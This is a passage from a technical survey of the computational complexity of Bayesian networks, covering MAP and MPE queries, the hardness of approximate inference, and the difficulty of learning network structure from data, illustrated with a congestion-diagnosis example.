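|---|---|---|---|
| Polytree, at most two parents per node | 2 | 2 | NP-complete |
| Naive Bayes | no limit for the class, 2 for features | 1 | NP-complete |
| Tree shaped like a hidden Markov model | at most 5 | 1 | NP-complete |
| Tree | at most 3 | 1 | NP-complete |
| Tree | 2 | 1 | in NP; hardness open in 2015 |

De Campos (2013) proved the result for three values in *NP-hardness of MAP in Ternary Tree Bayesian Networks*. In 2015, Kwisthout and de Campos listed the case of two-valued trees as an open problem. *Almost No News on the Complexity of MAP in Bayesian Networks* (De Campos, 2020) reports experiments on such trees that may suggest some special cases are tractable.

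Small treewidth makes each candidate easy to check, which brings MAP down from NP^PP to NP, but searching over the candidates is still NP-hard. De Campos also found an efficient approximation scheme for networks in which both the treewidth and the number of values per variable are bounded.

### When MAP is feasible

Kwisthout (2015), in *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks*, describes MAP as a combination of optimisation and inference that is tractable only when both parts are. Small treewidth makes the inference tractable, and several conditions do the same for the optimisation.

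The simplest case is a small number of MAP variables. Ten two-valued MAP variables have 1,024 candidate assignments, and a program can compute the probability of each. At small treewidth, this takes polynomial time if the number of MAP variables grows no faster than the logarithm of the network's size.

A very probable best answer also helps. Kwisthout adapts to MAP an algorithm that Bodlaender and others designed for the MPE, which goes through the variables in order and extends partial assignments one variable at a time. Extending an assignment can only lower its probability, so a search for an answer with posterior above q can drop any partial assignment that falls to q or below. With q = 0.4, the search for the congested patient's MPE goes as follows:

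1. Winter has probability 0.443 and the rest of the year 0.557, so both survive.
2. Of the four combinations of season and flu, only "not winter, no flu" survives, at 0.492.
3. Adding allergy gives 0.405, which survives, and adding no allergy gives 0.087, which does not.

At every stage, the partial assignments are mutually exclusive, so fewer than 1/q of them can have a probability above q. With 50 two-valued MAP variables and q = 0.3, at most three remain at each stage, and the search computes at most 300 probabilities instead of 2⁵⁰. Computing each probability is still an inference problem, so a highly probable answer makes MAP tractable only if the treewidth is small or there are very few variables to sum out. Kwisthout shows that even with a single MAP variable and a high q, deciding whether the variable's most likely value has a probability above q can be PP-complete.

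The difficulty of MAP also depends on where the MAP variables are in the graph. De Campos points out that if the MAP variables and the evidence split the graph into parts, an algorithm can solve the parts one after another. Exponential growth then comes only from MAP variables joined by a path with no other MAP variable or evidence on it. In Park and Darwiche's chain, the unobserved S nodes connect all the X variables in this way. If the MAP variables were the S and X nodes in the first half of the chain, elimination could sum out the second half from the far end and solve the problem in linear time.

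De Campos's exact algorithm uses this by working through a tree decomposition and keeping a table for each assignment to the MAP variables covered so far. It discards a table if another is at least as large in every entry and larger in one, because the discarded assignment cannot lead to a higher probability. In the worst case it discards nothing, but often few tables remain. It was compared with the established program SamIam on 18 queries about Insurance, a 27-variable network, with about 2¹⁴ candidates on average. SamIam took an average of 1,492 seconds, and de Campos's algorithm took 8.9 seconds.

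### Which of them is an explanation

Kwisthout notes that authors differ on what an explanation is. Park and Darwiche argue for MAP with the example of system diagnosis. An engineer wants to know which components have failed, but the MPE also specifies every component's inputs and outputs, which are of no particular interest. Including these details can change the diagnosis. Suppose diagnosis h₁ has probability 0.99, spread over 100 equal sub-cases, and diagnosis h₂ has probability 0.01 in a single case. Each sub-case of h₁ has probability 0.0099, so the MPE contains h₂, which is 99% likely to be false.

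The advantage of the MPE is that it gives a complete account. For the congested patient, it includes an allergy, which would cause the congestion, and a season in which allergies are common. MAP over flu alone gives "no flu", which is probably true but does not explain the congestion. With the MPE, the user also does not have to choose the MAP variables, and anyone can recompute its joint probability with one look-up per variable.

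Because the MPE assigns a value to every unobserved variable, it can be very improbable. In a network with 100 independent variables, each of which takes its most likely value with probability 0.9, the MPE has a probability of about 0.00003. A user who takes it as a description of what happened will almost certainly be wrong about at least one variable.

MAP and the MPE are the same when the question includes every unobserved variable. When it includes only some, MAP is the better answer because the number of ways to assign values to the others cannot distort it. The MPE takes less computation, which is a reason to compute it but not to prefer it as an explanation. The physician who gets "no flu" and wants a cause should add allergy to the MAP variables, which gives "no flu, allergy" with probability 0.490.

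Both criteria are based on the hypothesis's probability, but a probable hypothesis may not explain the evidence well. Kwisthout discusses a variant that chooses the assignment m that makes the evidence most likely, the one with the highest P(e given m). Congestion has probability 0.824 given flu and 0.258 given no flu, so flu is the better explanation by this standard, even though the patient probably does not have it. The variant is no easier to compute, since its decision problem is also NP^PP-complete in general and NP-complete on polytrees.

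## The limits of approximate inference

When the treewidth is too large for exact methods, users usually settle for an estimate. How much work this saves depends on what the estimate must guarantee. Suppose the true probability is p and an algorithm returns q. There are two common standards:

- **Additive error ε:** q lies between p − ε and p + ε.
- **Relative error ε:** q lies between p/(1 + ε) and p(1 + ε).

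If a disease has probability 0.001, an algorithm with an additive error of at most 0.01 can return zero, but one with a relative error of at most 0.01 must return a value between 0.00099 and 0.00101. A randomised algorithm only has to meet its error bound with high probability, and δ denotes the probability that it fails.

| Guarantee | No evidence | With evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Additive error, any fixed ε below 1/2 | easy for a randomised algorithm | NP-hard |
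| Relative error, any fixed ε | NP-hard | NP-hard |

### Sampling without evidence

The easy case needs only forward sampling, which Henrion described in 1986. For the congestion network, a program draws a season, then draws flu and allergy from the tables for that season, then draws congestion. The fraction of samples with flu is the estimate of P(flu). With N samples, the estimate is off by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2ε²N), so it is enough to take

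N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, this gives 18,445 samples. The formula doesn't include the number of variables or the treewidth. Drawing these samples from the 40 × 40 grid described earlier takes about 29.5 million table look-ups, whereas eliminating its variables row by row requires tables of 2.2 trillion entries. Cutting the risk of failure from 5% to one in a million only raises the number of samples to 72,544, but halving the error quadruples the number needed.

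This does not contradict the PP-completeness of the threshold question, because a probability may differ from the threshold by an exponentially small amount. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2019), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations*, show that counting the solutions of a formula with n variables remains #P-complete even if the answer may be off by 2^(n/2 − 2), which is an error of 2^(−n/2 − 2) in the probability that a uniformly random assignment satisfies the formula.

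The proof squares the number of solutions so that an approximate count is enough to recover the exact one. For example, the formula "x₁ and (x₂ or x₃)" has three solutions. Adding a variable y to make "if y, then the old formula" gives 11 solutions, 8 with y false and 3 with y true. Joining this formula by "and" to a copy with fresh variables gives 11² = 121 solutions. The new formula has eight variables, for which the estimate may be off by at most 4, so it lies between 117 and 125. Its square root therefore rounds to 11, and subtracting the 8 solutions with y false leaves the original three.

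It is less clear whether a deterministic algorithm can match forward sampling. Kwisthout argues in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* that it can if no variable has more than d parents, because the coin tosses then need to be independent only in groups of d, and a program can try every outcome of such tosses in polynomial time. An example with three tosses shows a gap in this argument. If the third toss is heads exactly when the first two differ, any two of the tosses are independent, but the number of heads is always even. A network with two parents per node can test whether the number of heads is odd, which has probability 1/2 for fair independent tosses and 0 for these. Kwisthout's conclusion may still be true, since it would follow from the standard conjecture that randomness is never essential for polynomial-time computation.

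### Relative error and the zero test

In the network that encodes a 3-SAT formula, the output Y is true with probability equal to the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ. However large ε is, an estimate with a relative guarantee is zero exactly when this probability is zero, so we can use it to tell whether the formula is satisfiable. Sampling has the same difficulty, because smaller probabilities take more samples to estimate to a given relative error. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, note that it is NP-hard even to determine whether the required number of samples is finite.

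Roth proved that even approximate counting is intractable for most of the restricted formulas he studied, which largely rules out avoiding the problem by considering only networks in which the probability is never zero. For example, formulas whose clauses all have the form "x or y" always have a solution, but a large enough approximate count can still be used to answer an NP-hard question.

For such a formula with ten variables, let k be the largest number of variables that can be false together without violating a clause. Finding k is NP-hard in general. Replacing each variable with 100 copies, and each clause "x or y" with clauses that join every copy of x to every copy of y, gives a formula with at least (2¹⁰⁰ − 1)ᵏ solutions and at most 2¹⁰ times as many. Raising k by one multiplies the number of solutions by about 2¹⁰⁰, so an estimate of that number is enough to determine k even if it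 is wrong by a factor of 2⁴⁰ in either direction.

With a good SAT solver, approximate counting is nevertheless much easier than exact counting. It uses random parity constraints, each of which requires the number of true variables in a random subset to be even, or to be odd, and removes about half the solutions. To tell whether a formula has at least 1,024 solutions or at most 64, a program adds ten such constraints and uses the solver to check whether any solution remains. A solution remains more than half the time if the formula has 1,024 or more, but at most one time in sixteen if it has 64 or fewer. Repeating the test a modest number of times separates the two cases, but the method guarantees nothing for counts in between.

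Chakraborty and colleagues report that related algorithms estimate the count itself to within a chosen relative error for formulas with almost a million variables. A posterior is a ratio of two counts, so if each count is within a factor of 1.05, the posterior is within a factor of about 1.1. Huggins, following Roth, describes relative approximation as #P-complete, but NP-hard is the safer description. If approximating were as hard as exact counting, a randomised algorithm with a SAT solver could solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, and the hierarchy would collapse.

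### What evidence changes

Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that once there is evidence, approximating a probability to within an additive error ε becomes NP-hard for every ε below 1/2. According to Kwisthout, their proof needs only one observed variable and at most three parents per node. The limit cannot be higher than 1/2, because an algorithm that always returns 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5.

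Adding two variables to the 3-SAT network shows why the result holds. Let Z be a root variable that is true with probability 2^(−2n), where n is the number of variables in the formula, and let W be true when Y or Z is true. The query is the posterior probability of Y given that W is true.

If the formula has no solution, Y is never true, so Z must have caused W and the posterior of Y is 0. If the formula has at least one solution, Y is true with probability at least 2⁻ⁿ, far more than the probability of Z. With ten variables and one solution, the posterior of Y is about 0.999. Any estimate with an error below 0.49 therefore separates the two cases and decides whether the formula is satisfiable.

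Randomness does not help here. Huggins states that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm with either kind of guarantee would imply NP ⊆ RP, where RP is the class of problems that randomised polynomial-time algorithms can solve without ever wrongly answering "yes". Theorists consider NP ⊆ RP about as unlikely as P = NP. The proofs do not use the exponential time hypothesis, so they would still hold if it were refuted.

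The simplest way to include evidence in sampling is rejection sampling, which discards every sample that doesn't match the evidence and keeps a fraction P(e) of the draws. For the congested patient, P(e) is 0.3285, so 18,445 usable samples take about 56,000 draws. But if a patient has 30 independent findings, each as likely to be present as absent, their combination has probability 2⁻³⁰, even though no single finding is unusual. Each usable sample then takes about 1.07 billion draws. At a million draws a second, that is 18 minutes per sample and 229 days for the full set.

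### Tables without extreme ratios

Likelihood weighting avoids discarding samples. The program draws values only for the unobserved variables and weights each sample by the probability of the evidence given those values. For the congested patient, a sample with flu and no allergy has weight 0.8, and one with neither has weight 0.1. The program estimates the posterior probability of flu as the total weight of the samples with flu divided by the total weight of all samples.

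This works well if the weights are similar in size. But in the 3-SAT network with Y observed to be true, every weight is 0 or 1, and the method is no better than rejection sampling. In 1997 Dagum and Luby gave a condition that rules this out. It uses the local variance bound B, which measures how much a variable's probabilities can change with its parents. Each value of a variable has a largest and a smallest probability in the variable's table as the parents vary, and B is the largest ratio between the two for any value of any variable. In the congestion network, the probability of no congestion is 0.9 with neither illness and 0.05 with both, so B is 18.

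With k observed variables, the largest possible weight is at most Bᵏ times the smallest, and in the worst case the number of samples needed for a given relative error grows roughly in proportion to this ratio. Dagum and Luby's algorithm therefore takes polynomial time when B, the number of observed variables and ε are all bounded. Kwisthout points out that the bound on B need only apply to the observed variables and the query, so other tables may contain zeros. Pradhan and Dagum (1996), in *Optimal Monte Carlo Estimation of Belief Network Inference*, had developed two variants of likelihood weighting with polynomial-time guarantees for more networks than earlier algorithms covered. Both variants use a stopping rule that ends the simulation once there are enough samples.

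The limit on the amount of evidence is essential. With B = 18, the weights can differ by a factor of 5,832 when three variables are observed and by about 5 × 10³⁷ when thirty are. Dagum and Luby proved that if the number of observations is unlimited, additive approximation is NP-hard for every B above 1 and every ε below 1/2. Many weak observations can together act like one certain observation. For example, a hundred independent test results, each twice as likely if a hypothesis is true as if it is false, multiply the odds in its favour by 2¹⁰⁰.

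Huggins concludes from the 1997 algorithm that determinism is what makes inference hard, and that inference is tractable as long as the variables are really random. This is true only when few variables are observed.

### Which quantities must be bounded

Treewidth plays no part in any of these guarantees. To find out what replaces it, Kwisthout adapted fixed-parameter tractability to randomised algorithms. A problem is fixed-error randomised tractable if a polynomial-time algorithm beats a coin flip by a margin that depends only on the parameter, or shrinks no faster than a polynomial in the input size. Repeating the algorithm then makes the answer reliable. For queries with evidence, the main results are:

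| Bounded quantities | Additive error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1/ε, parents per node, number of observations | hard | hard |
| 1/ε, 1/P(e) | tractable | hard |
| 1/ε, B, number of observations | tractable | tractable |
| 1/ε, dependence value | tractable | tractable |

The relative-error case in the second row, which Kwisthout lists as open, is NP-hard. Relative approximation is NP-hard even without evidence, and adding an unrelated observation of probability 1/2 doesn't change the answer, so the problem remains as hard.

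Dagum and Chavez's dependence value resembles B but takes the evidence into account and multiplies the ratios of all the variables, so it tends to grow exponentially with the size of the network. Fifty variables with a ratio of 1.5 each give a value of about 640 million. Computing it also normally requires the posteriors that the user wants to estimate.

Kwisthout also lists approximation as tractable when ε is fixed and the posterior being estimated is not small. This is correct for the number of samples needed from the posterior distribution, but it doesn't account for the time needed to draw them. For example, we can add a variable H to the network with Y, Z and W, where H is true with probability 0.9 if Y is true and 0.5 otherwise. Given W, the posterior of H is about 0.9 if the formula is satisfiable and 0.5 if it is not. Neither value is small, but an estimate with error of at most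 0.1 would decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

### Approximating a MAP answer

A MAP query returns an assignment instead of a number, so "approximately right" can mean several things. Kwisthout distinguishes an answer that is nearly as probable as the best one, an answer that agrees with it on most variables, and an answer that ranks among the m most probable.

These aims can conflict. The congested patient's second most probable explanation differs from the most probable one on every variable. "Not winter, flu, allergy" agrees with the most probable one on two of the three variables, but its posterior probability is 0.029, tied for the lowest of the eight explanations.

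All three aims are NP-hard in general, and the network with Y, Z and W is enough to show this. If Y is the only MAP variable and W is the evidence, the correct answer is "true" exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

- **Probability:** The wrong answer has a posterior of at most 2⁻ⁿ. For ten or more variables, any answer within 0.9 of the best posterior, or within a factor of 1,000 of it, must be the correct one.
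- **Agreement:** Give Y any number of exact copies and make them the MAP variables. In the best answer they all have the same value, so getting just one of them right decides satisfiability.
- **Rank:** Add three unconnected fair coins to the MAP variables. The eight best answers then tie, and all contain the correct value of Y, so any answer from the top eight will do.

Kwisthout devised the copies and the extra coins. He also surveys earlier results showing that the MPE can be hard to approximate too. For example, Abdelbar and Hedetniemi proved in 1998 that finding an assignment whose probability is within any constant factor of the highest is NP-hard, even with two-valued variables, at most three parents per node and no evidence.

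The difficulty of approximation with additive error depends on whether the error is measured in the posterior or in the joint probability with the evidence. The search described earlier, which drops improbable partial assignments, takes polynomial time to find an MPE answer whose joint probability exceeds a fixed constant. If it goes through the variables from parents to children, with the observed ones fixed, the probability of each partial assignment is a product of table entries. Kwisthout states that finding such an MPE answer is NP-hard, which cannot be right unless P = NP.

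Kwisthout also argued, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, that efficient approximation by probability, agreement or rank requires small treewidth. The assumption FPT ≠ W[1] can partly replace that hypothesis, because adding Z and W to the constraint networks described earlier barely changes their treewidth. Unless FPT = W[1], no algorithm achieves any of the three kinds of approximation on all networks in time f(G) · ‖B‖^c for a fixed c, where G is the moral graph and ‖B‖ is the size of the network.

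A fourth notion, expectation-approximation, asks for an algorithm that probably returns the best answer and promises nothing about the answers it returns otherwise. Many practical methods for MAP, such as repeated local search, aim at this. It too is intractable in general unless NP ⊆ BPP, but Kwisthout found a case in which large treewidth does no harm. There is no evidence, and the only MAP variable has two values and no children. If its likelier value has probability q, forward sampling identifies that value with a failure rate below δ after

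N = ln(1/√δ) / (q − 1/2)²

samples. At 95% confidence, this is 150 samples for q = 0.6 and 14,979 for q = 0.51. The problem remains PP-complete in general because q may be extremely close to 1/2. The absence of evidence is crucial, since in the network with W observed, the likelier value of Y has a posterior close to 1 and is still NP-hard to find.

Sampling can also be combined with exhaustive search. If there are few MAP variables, a program can try every assignment to them and sample the rest. Kwisthout's "most frugal explanation" sums exactly over the variables expected to matter and samples the others, which is feasible if few variables matter, the treewidth is small and the leading answer is ahead by a clear margin.

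### Methods without error bounds

Much practical software uses methods with weaker guarantees. One such method, belief propagation, passes messages much like those in a junction tree, but between neighbours in the original network. On a polytree, two passes give exact posteriors. In a graph with loops, the program repeats the updates until the messages stop changing, which may never happen. Even if they converge, the resulting posteriors can be wrong, because information that travels around a loop is counted again as if it were new.

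Variational methods replace the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. The mean-field version treats all unobserved variables as independent. Its optimum gives a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of the evidence, but the bound may be loose and there is no corresponding guarantee for the posteriors. For the congested patient, the two methods give:

| Posterior | Exact | Loopy belief propagation | Mean field |
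|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | 0.314 | 0.292 | 0.189 |
| Allergy | 0.548 | 0.553 | 0.641 |
| Winter | 0.443 | 0.436 | 0.350 |

The mean-field lower bound on the probability of congestion is 0.251, and the true value is 0.3285. Mean field overstates the probability of the most probable explanation because it cannot represent flu and allergy as alternative causes of the congestion.

Markov chain Monte Carlo starts from one assignment and repeatedly makes random changes, chosen so that in the long run it visits assignments in proportion to their posterior probability. Reaching those proportions can take exponentially many steps, and programs often stop much earlier. Chakraborty and colleagues say that such truncated runs, like loopy belief propagation, often work well but have no error bound. They consider both methods inappropriate for diagnosing a life-threatening disease when the treatment is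 risky.

Small errors can also change a decision in the congestion example. Loopy belief propagation's estimate of the probability of flu is off by only about 0.02, but the physician who prescribes an antiviral when that probability exceeds 0.3 would withhold it using the estimate, even though the exact posterior is above the threshold.

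## Learning a network from data

The queries discussed so far all require a finished network. If no expert can supply one, an analyst must learn it from records of past cases by choosing a graph and filling in its tables. If the graph is known and the records are complete, the analyst can fill in the tables just by counting cases. Finding the best graph is NP-hard, even within some families of graphs on which inference is easy.

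### Filling in the tables

Suppose a clinic has records of 200 patients, 100 seen in winter and 100 in the rest of the year. Twenty of the winter patients had flu, and five of the others did. The likelihood of a set of probability tables is the probability of the records under a network with those tables. The flu probabilities that maximise the likelihood are the observed fractions, 20/100 = 0.2 for winter and 5/100 = 0.05 for the rest of the year.

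The same rule works for a network of any size. The probability of a complete record is the product of one entry from each table, so the log-likelihood is a sum in which each table has its own terms. The analyst can therefore maximise each table's terms separately and needs only one pass through the records, however large the treewidth.

Probabilities for rare combinations of parent values are hard to estimate reliably. In the congestion example, only 2% of patients have both flu and an allergy, or about four in 200. If all four are congested, the observed fraction is 1, and the network assigns probability 0 to an uncongested patient with both illnesses. A common remedy is to add imaginary records, which act as a Bayesian prior. Adding one congested and one uncongested patient for each combination changes the estimate to 5/6.

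### Scoring a graph

*Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth* (Nie, Mauá and colleagues, 2018) points out that adding parents to a variable keeps raising the likelihood, so the graph with the highest likelihood has far too many arrows and predicts new cases poorly. Most methods therefore maximise a score that penalises complexity. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), for example, is the log-likelihood minus ½ log N for each free parameter in the probability tables, where N is the number of records.

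The arrow from season to flu adds one number to the flu table. If the records match the example's probabilities, it also raises the log-likelihood, measured in base 2, by 0.039 bits per patient. With 40 patients, the gain is 1.6 bits, which is less than the 2.7-bit penalty for the extra number, so the graph without the arrow scores higher. The graph with the arrow scores higher at 200 patients, where the gain is 7.9 bits and the penalty is 3.8.

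Silander and Myllymäki (2012), in *A Simple Approach for Finding the Globally Optimal Bayesian Network Structure*, note that BIC and several other popular scores are sums over the variables:

score(G) = Σᵢ scoreᵢ(parents of Xᵢ in G)

Another is BDe, a Bayesian score that depends on a prior like the imaginary patients above. A program can compute each local score once and reuse it in every graph where the variable has the same parents.

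The program can't choose the best parents for each variable separately, because the result may contain a cycle, which a Bayesian network does not allow. For example, season may be the best parent for allergy and allergy the best parent for season. With four variables, each has eight possible parent sets, which makes 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations, of which only 543 are acyclic. Islam, Elrefaey and Pan (2026), in *Directional Evidence Guided Search-Space Reduction for Exact DAG Learning*, give the number of combinations for n variables as 2^(n(n−1)). For ten variables that is about 1.2 × 10²⁷, of which about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ are acyclic. Scoring the acyclic ones at a billion graphs a second would take more than 130 years.

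### Hard with one record, and hard with unlimited data

*Learning Bayesian Networks is NP-Complete* (Chickering, 1996) shows that deciding whether some graph with at most K parents per variable reaches a given BDe score is NP-complete for every K above 1. For K = 1, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

Chickering's proof starts from the feedback arc set problem, the problem of finding the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves a directed graph without cycles. The proof creates one variable for each node of that graph and five more for each arrow. The prior is chosen so that each group of five scores best when its learned arrows form a path in the direction of the original arrow. If every group took its best form, the learned graph would contain all the original cycles. A Bayesian network cannot contain cycles, so at least one group on each cycle must take another form, which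 multiplies the score by 24/25 at best. For the cycle a → b → c → a, changing one group is enough. In general, the best score determines how many arrows one must remove.

The data in this proof consist of a single record in which every variable has the value 1, so all the difficulty comes from an elaborate prior. This left open whether learning becomes easy with plenty of data. *Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard* (Chickering, Meek and Heckerman, 2012; first presented in 2003, journal version 2004) showed that it does not.

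They considered consistent scores, a class that includes BIC and most Bayesian scores. With enough data, a consistent score ranks graphs that can represent the true distribution above those that cannot, and ranks graphs that can represent it higher if they have fewer parameters. Learning from unlimited data then amounts to finding the graph with the fewest parameters that can represent a given distribution. The proof again uses feedback arc sets, now with a group of seven variables for each arrow and a hidden variable that is summed out of the distribution. Each group of variables that departs from its best form adds two parameters.

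| | 1996 result | Large-sample result |
|---|---|---|
| Data | one record | the true distribution itself |
| Score | BDe with a special prior | any consistent score |
| Parent limits for which learning is hard | every limit of 2 or more | every limit of 3 or more, and no limit |

The large-sample problem stays hard even if the learner can consult an oracle that computes any probability or tests whether two variables are independent given others, so neither sampling noise nor the difficulty of inference is the cause of the hardness. Both hardness results rule out a polynomial-time algorithm assuming only that P ≠ NP, so the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis does not affect them.

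The hidden variables matter because they produce distributions whose dependences no graph over the observed variables matches exactly. If some graph matches exactly, and the learner knows a constant limit on the number of parents per variable, a polynomial number of independence tests is enough to find it. Greedy equivalence search, a popular method, adds arrows one at a time while the score rises and then removes them in the same way. Torrijos, Puerta and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Greedy Algorithm for Scalable Bayesian Network Fusion via Minimum Cut Analysis*, state that it reaches an optimal graph given enough data, a graph that matches exactly, and a consistent score. Chickering and colleagues doubt that these conditions hold in most real applications.

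Finding a small network is NP-hard even when one is known to exist. *Learnability of Parameter-Bounded Bayes Nets* (Bhattacharyya, Choo and colleagues, 2024) shows this for a learner that receives a distribution and a guarantee that some network with at most p parameters represents it. Suppose a fast algorithm could find such a network whenever the guarantee is true. One could run it on any of the hard distributions above, without knowing whether a small network exists, then count the output's parameters and use an independence oracle to verify that it represents the distribution. The output would pass both checks exactly when a small network exists, so the algorithm would solve a problem that is NP-hard even with the oracle.

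### Trees

Learning is easy if each variable may have at most one parent. Edmonds devised the algorithm for this case, and Chow and Liu simplified it in 1968. It uses mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. Under this limit, a network's log-likelihood per record is a constant plus the sum of the mutual information of its linked pairs, so the best tree has the largest total. To find it, the algorithm goes through the pairs from highest to lowest mutual information and adds each link that does not close a loop.

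For the congestion network, the true probabilities give these values:

| Pair | Mutual information (bits) | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy, congestion | 0.161 | add |
| Flu, congestion | 0.109 | add |
| Season, allergy | 0.091 | add |
| Season, flu | 0.039 | skip, closes a loop |
| Flu, allergy | 0.005 | skip |
| Season, congestion | 0.005 | skip |

With ten variables there are 10⁸ possible trees, but the algorithm needs only the 45 pairwise values.

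Any node can serve as the root. With season as the root, the tree is season → allergy → congestion → flu. Mutual information is symmetric, so reversing all the arrows gives the same likelihood. An analyst who reads the arrows as causes would conclude that congestion causes flu, and no amount of data of this kind would correct the mistake.

### Polytrees

Polytrees allow several parents per variable and still permit fast computation of posteriors, so they look like the natural next step. Dasgupta (2013), in *Learning Polytrees*, a paper from 1999, measures a structure by its cost, the average number of bits of uncertainty per record that remain once each variable's parents are known. Lower cost means higher likelihood. For the congestion example:

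| Structure | Cost (bits) | P(flu given congestion and allergy) |
|---|---|---|
| No arrows | 3.268 | 0.125 |
| Best tree | 2.907 | 0.314 |
| Best polytree: season → allergy → congestion ← flu | 2.850 | 0.162 |
| True graph | 2.811 | 0.106 |

In the last column, an allergy makes flu less likely because it accounts for the congestion. The tree misses this effect because its flu variable depends on allergy only through congestion. Once the physician knows that the patient is congested, learning about the allergy doesn't change the tree's probability of flu. The polytree has both illnesses as parents of congestion and captures most of the effect.

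Two parents can also matter only in combination. If X is 1 exactly when two fair coins differ, each coin alone has zero mutual information with X, but together they determine it. An algorithm that links the pair of variables with the highest mutual information at each step would never find these arrows. Dasgupta proved that, for some constant c above 1, it is NP-hard to find a polytree with at most two parents per node whose cost is within a factor c of the lowest. The proof encodes a 3-SAT formula so that each clause node can point to only one variable node without closing a loop. That arrow identifies a variable that satisfies the clause, and the cost is higher if two clauses require opposite values of the same variable.

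Dasgupta proved that the best tree leaves at most 1 + U/L times as much uncertainty as the best polytree, where U and L are the highest and lowest uncertainties of single variables. A polytree on n nodes has at most n − 1 arrows, so it has at least as many parentless nodes as nodes with several parents. Each parentless node contributes at least L to the polytree's total uncertainty, while cutting all the arrows into a node with several parents adds at most U. Dasgupta also gives a bound of 7/2 + ½ log₂(U/L), which is lower only when U is more than about 3.4 times L.

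The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. In the congestion example, U is 1 bit and L is 0.544 bits, so the simple bound allows a cost up to 2.84 times that of the best polytree. Even the graph with no arrows satisfies this bound, since its cost is only 1.15 times that of the best polytree. A ratio of costs is informative mainly when the best structure leaves little uncertainty.

In *Exact and Approximate Algorithms for Polytree Learning*, Harviainen, Sommer and Sorge (2026) instead measure the improvement in score over a network with no arrows. Their greedy algorithm repeatedly adds the highest-scoring parent set that does not close a loop, where a loop counts whichever way its arrows point. If no variable may have more than k parents, the resulting polytree achieves at least 1/(k + 1) of the best possible improvement. This is because adding a set of k parents can conflict with at most k +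 1 parent sets in the best polytree, one for the same variable and one for each loop that the k new links close, and none of these scores higher than the set just added. On the congestion example, with k = 2 and likelihood as the score, the algorithm first makes flu and allergy the parents of congestion, then links season to allergy, which gives the best polytree.

Harviainen and colleagues show that this factor is close to the best possible for a polynomial-time algorithm if the Unique Games Conjecture is true. Without a limit on the number of parents, no polynomial-time algorithm can give a useful guarantee unless P = NP.

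Exact algorithms for learning polytrees take exponential time. *On the Parameterized Complexity of Polytree Learning* (2021) gave the first whose running time is a constant to the power n times a polynomial, where n is the number of variables and the constant is 3. Harviainen and colleagues match this and reduce the time to (2 + ε)ⁿ, for any ε > 0, when each node has at most a constant number k of parents. Their algorithm builds the polytree one node at a time and keeps track of two sets, the nodes whose parents it has already chosen and those nodes together with their parents. There are 3ⁿ such pairs of sets. But if the algorithm always explores the smallest unexplored branch first, the two sets differ by at most about k log n nodes, which leaves little more than 2ⁿ pairs to consider. For 20 variables, 3ⁿ is about 3.5 billion and 2ⁿ is about one million.

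They also prove that, if the set cover conjecture holds, there is no fixed ε > 0 for which an algorithm can take 2^((1−ε)n) time for every constant parent limit. The conjecture is a similar lower bound on the time needed to cover n items with as few small sets as possible. The new 3-SAT algorithms do not directly refute it, because the natural translation of set cover into 3-SAT needs about n log n variables, and with that many variables the algorithms take longer than 2ⁿ time.

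### Exact search over subsets

Without restrictions on the graph, exact search also takes about 2ⁿ time. Every acyclic graph has a sink, a variable with no outgoing arrows. If one removes a sink from the best network on a set W of variables, the rest must be the best network on the remaining variables, since otherwise one could replace it with a better one. This gives a recurrence:

best(W) = the maximum over s in W of [ best(W without s) + the highest local score of s with parents from W without s ]

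A program starts with the empty set and works up to the full set, storing one number per subset. It then retraces its choices to recover the graph. Silander and Myllymäki's version, first published in 2006, computes n · 2^(n−1) local scores from the data and then applies the recurrence to the 2ⁿ subsets.

| Variables | Acyclic graphs | Subsets | Local scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 543 | 16 | 32 |
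| 10 | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| 29 | far more | 537 million | 7.8 billion |
| 40 | far more | 1.1 trillion | 22 trillion |

They ran the program on 30 public data sets with up to 20 variables, and none took more than 13 minutes on a laptop of the time. Their largest example had 29 variables, and they considered up to 32 feasible. Memory is a severe limit, because the scores of all subsets of 40 variables would take more than four terabytes at four bytes each. *A survey of Bayesian Network structure learning* (2021) describes a 2011 method by Yuan and Malone that searches the same subsets without evaluating all of them and is several times faster.

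Integer programming can handle larger networks if most parent sets are implausible. Yang and Chen (2025) describe the standard formulation in *Inexact Column Generation for Bayesian Network Structure Learning via Difference-of-Submodular Optimization*. A yes-or-no variable for each node and possible parent set records whether the graph uses that set. Constraints prevent cycles by ensuring that every group of nodes includes at least one with no parents in the group. With n nodes, the full formulation has about n · 2^(n−1) variables and 2ⁿ constraints, so solvers add constraints only when a candidate solution violates them. Many also limit the number of parents each node can have. Yang and Chen add promising parent sets during the search, using a fast method that does not guarantee an optimal result.

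Limiting the candidate graphs before the search can exclude the best one. In one of Silander and Myllymäki's data sets, the best network has a node with seven parents, while an earlier study of the same data had allowed at most six. Islam and colleagues use statistical tests to discard unlikely parents, then search exactly among the graphs that remain. They prove that if the tests wrongly discard each true arrow with probability at most ε, the true graph survives with probability at least 1 − mε, where m is its number of arrows. With 40 arrows and ε = 1%, this lower bound is only 60%.

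Even an exact search finds only the graph that is best under the chosen score. For a hepatitis data set with 20 variables, Silander and Myllymäki's best network under BDe has a node with 13 parents. Those parents have at least 8,192 possible combinations of values, but the data set has only 155 patients. Under BIC, no node in the best network has more than two parents. On another data set, they could get a best network with any number of arrows by changing the weight of the BDe prior.

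### When few pairs of variables can interact

People working on real problems often know which variables could depend on each other. The superstructure is an undirected graph that links two variables if either appears in a candidate parent set with a nonzero score for the other. *The Complexity of Bayesian Network Learning* (Ganian and Korchemna, 2026), first presented in 2021, examines which properties of this graph make learning fixed-parameter tractable.

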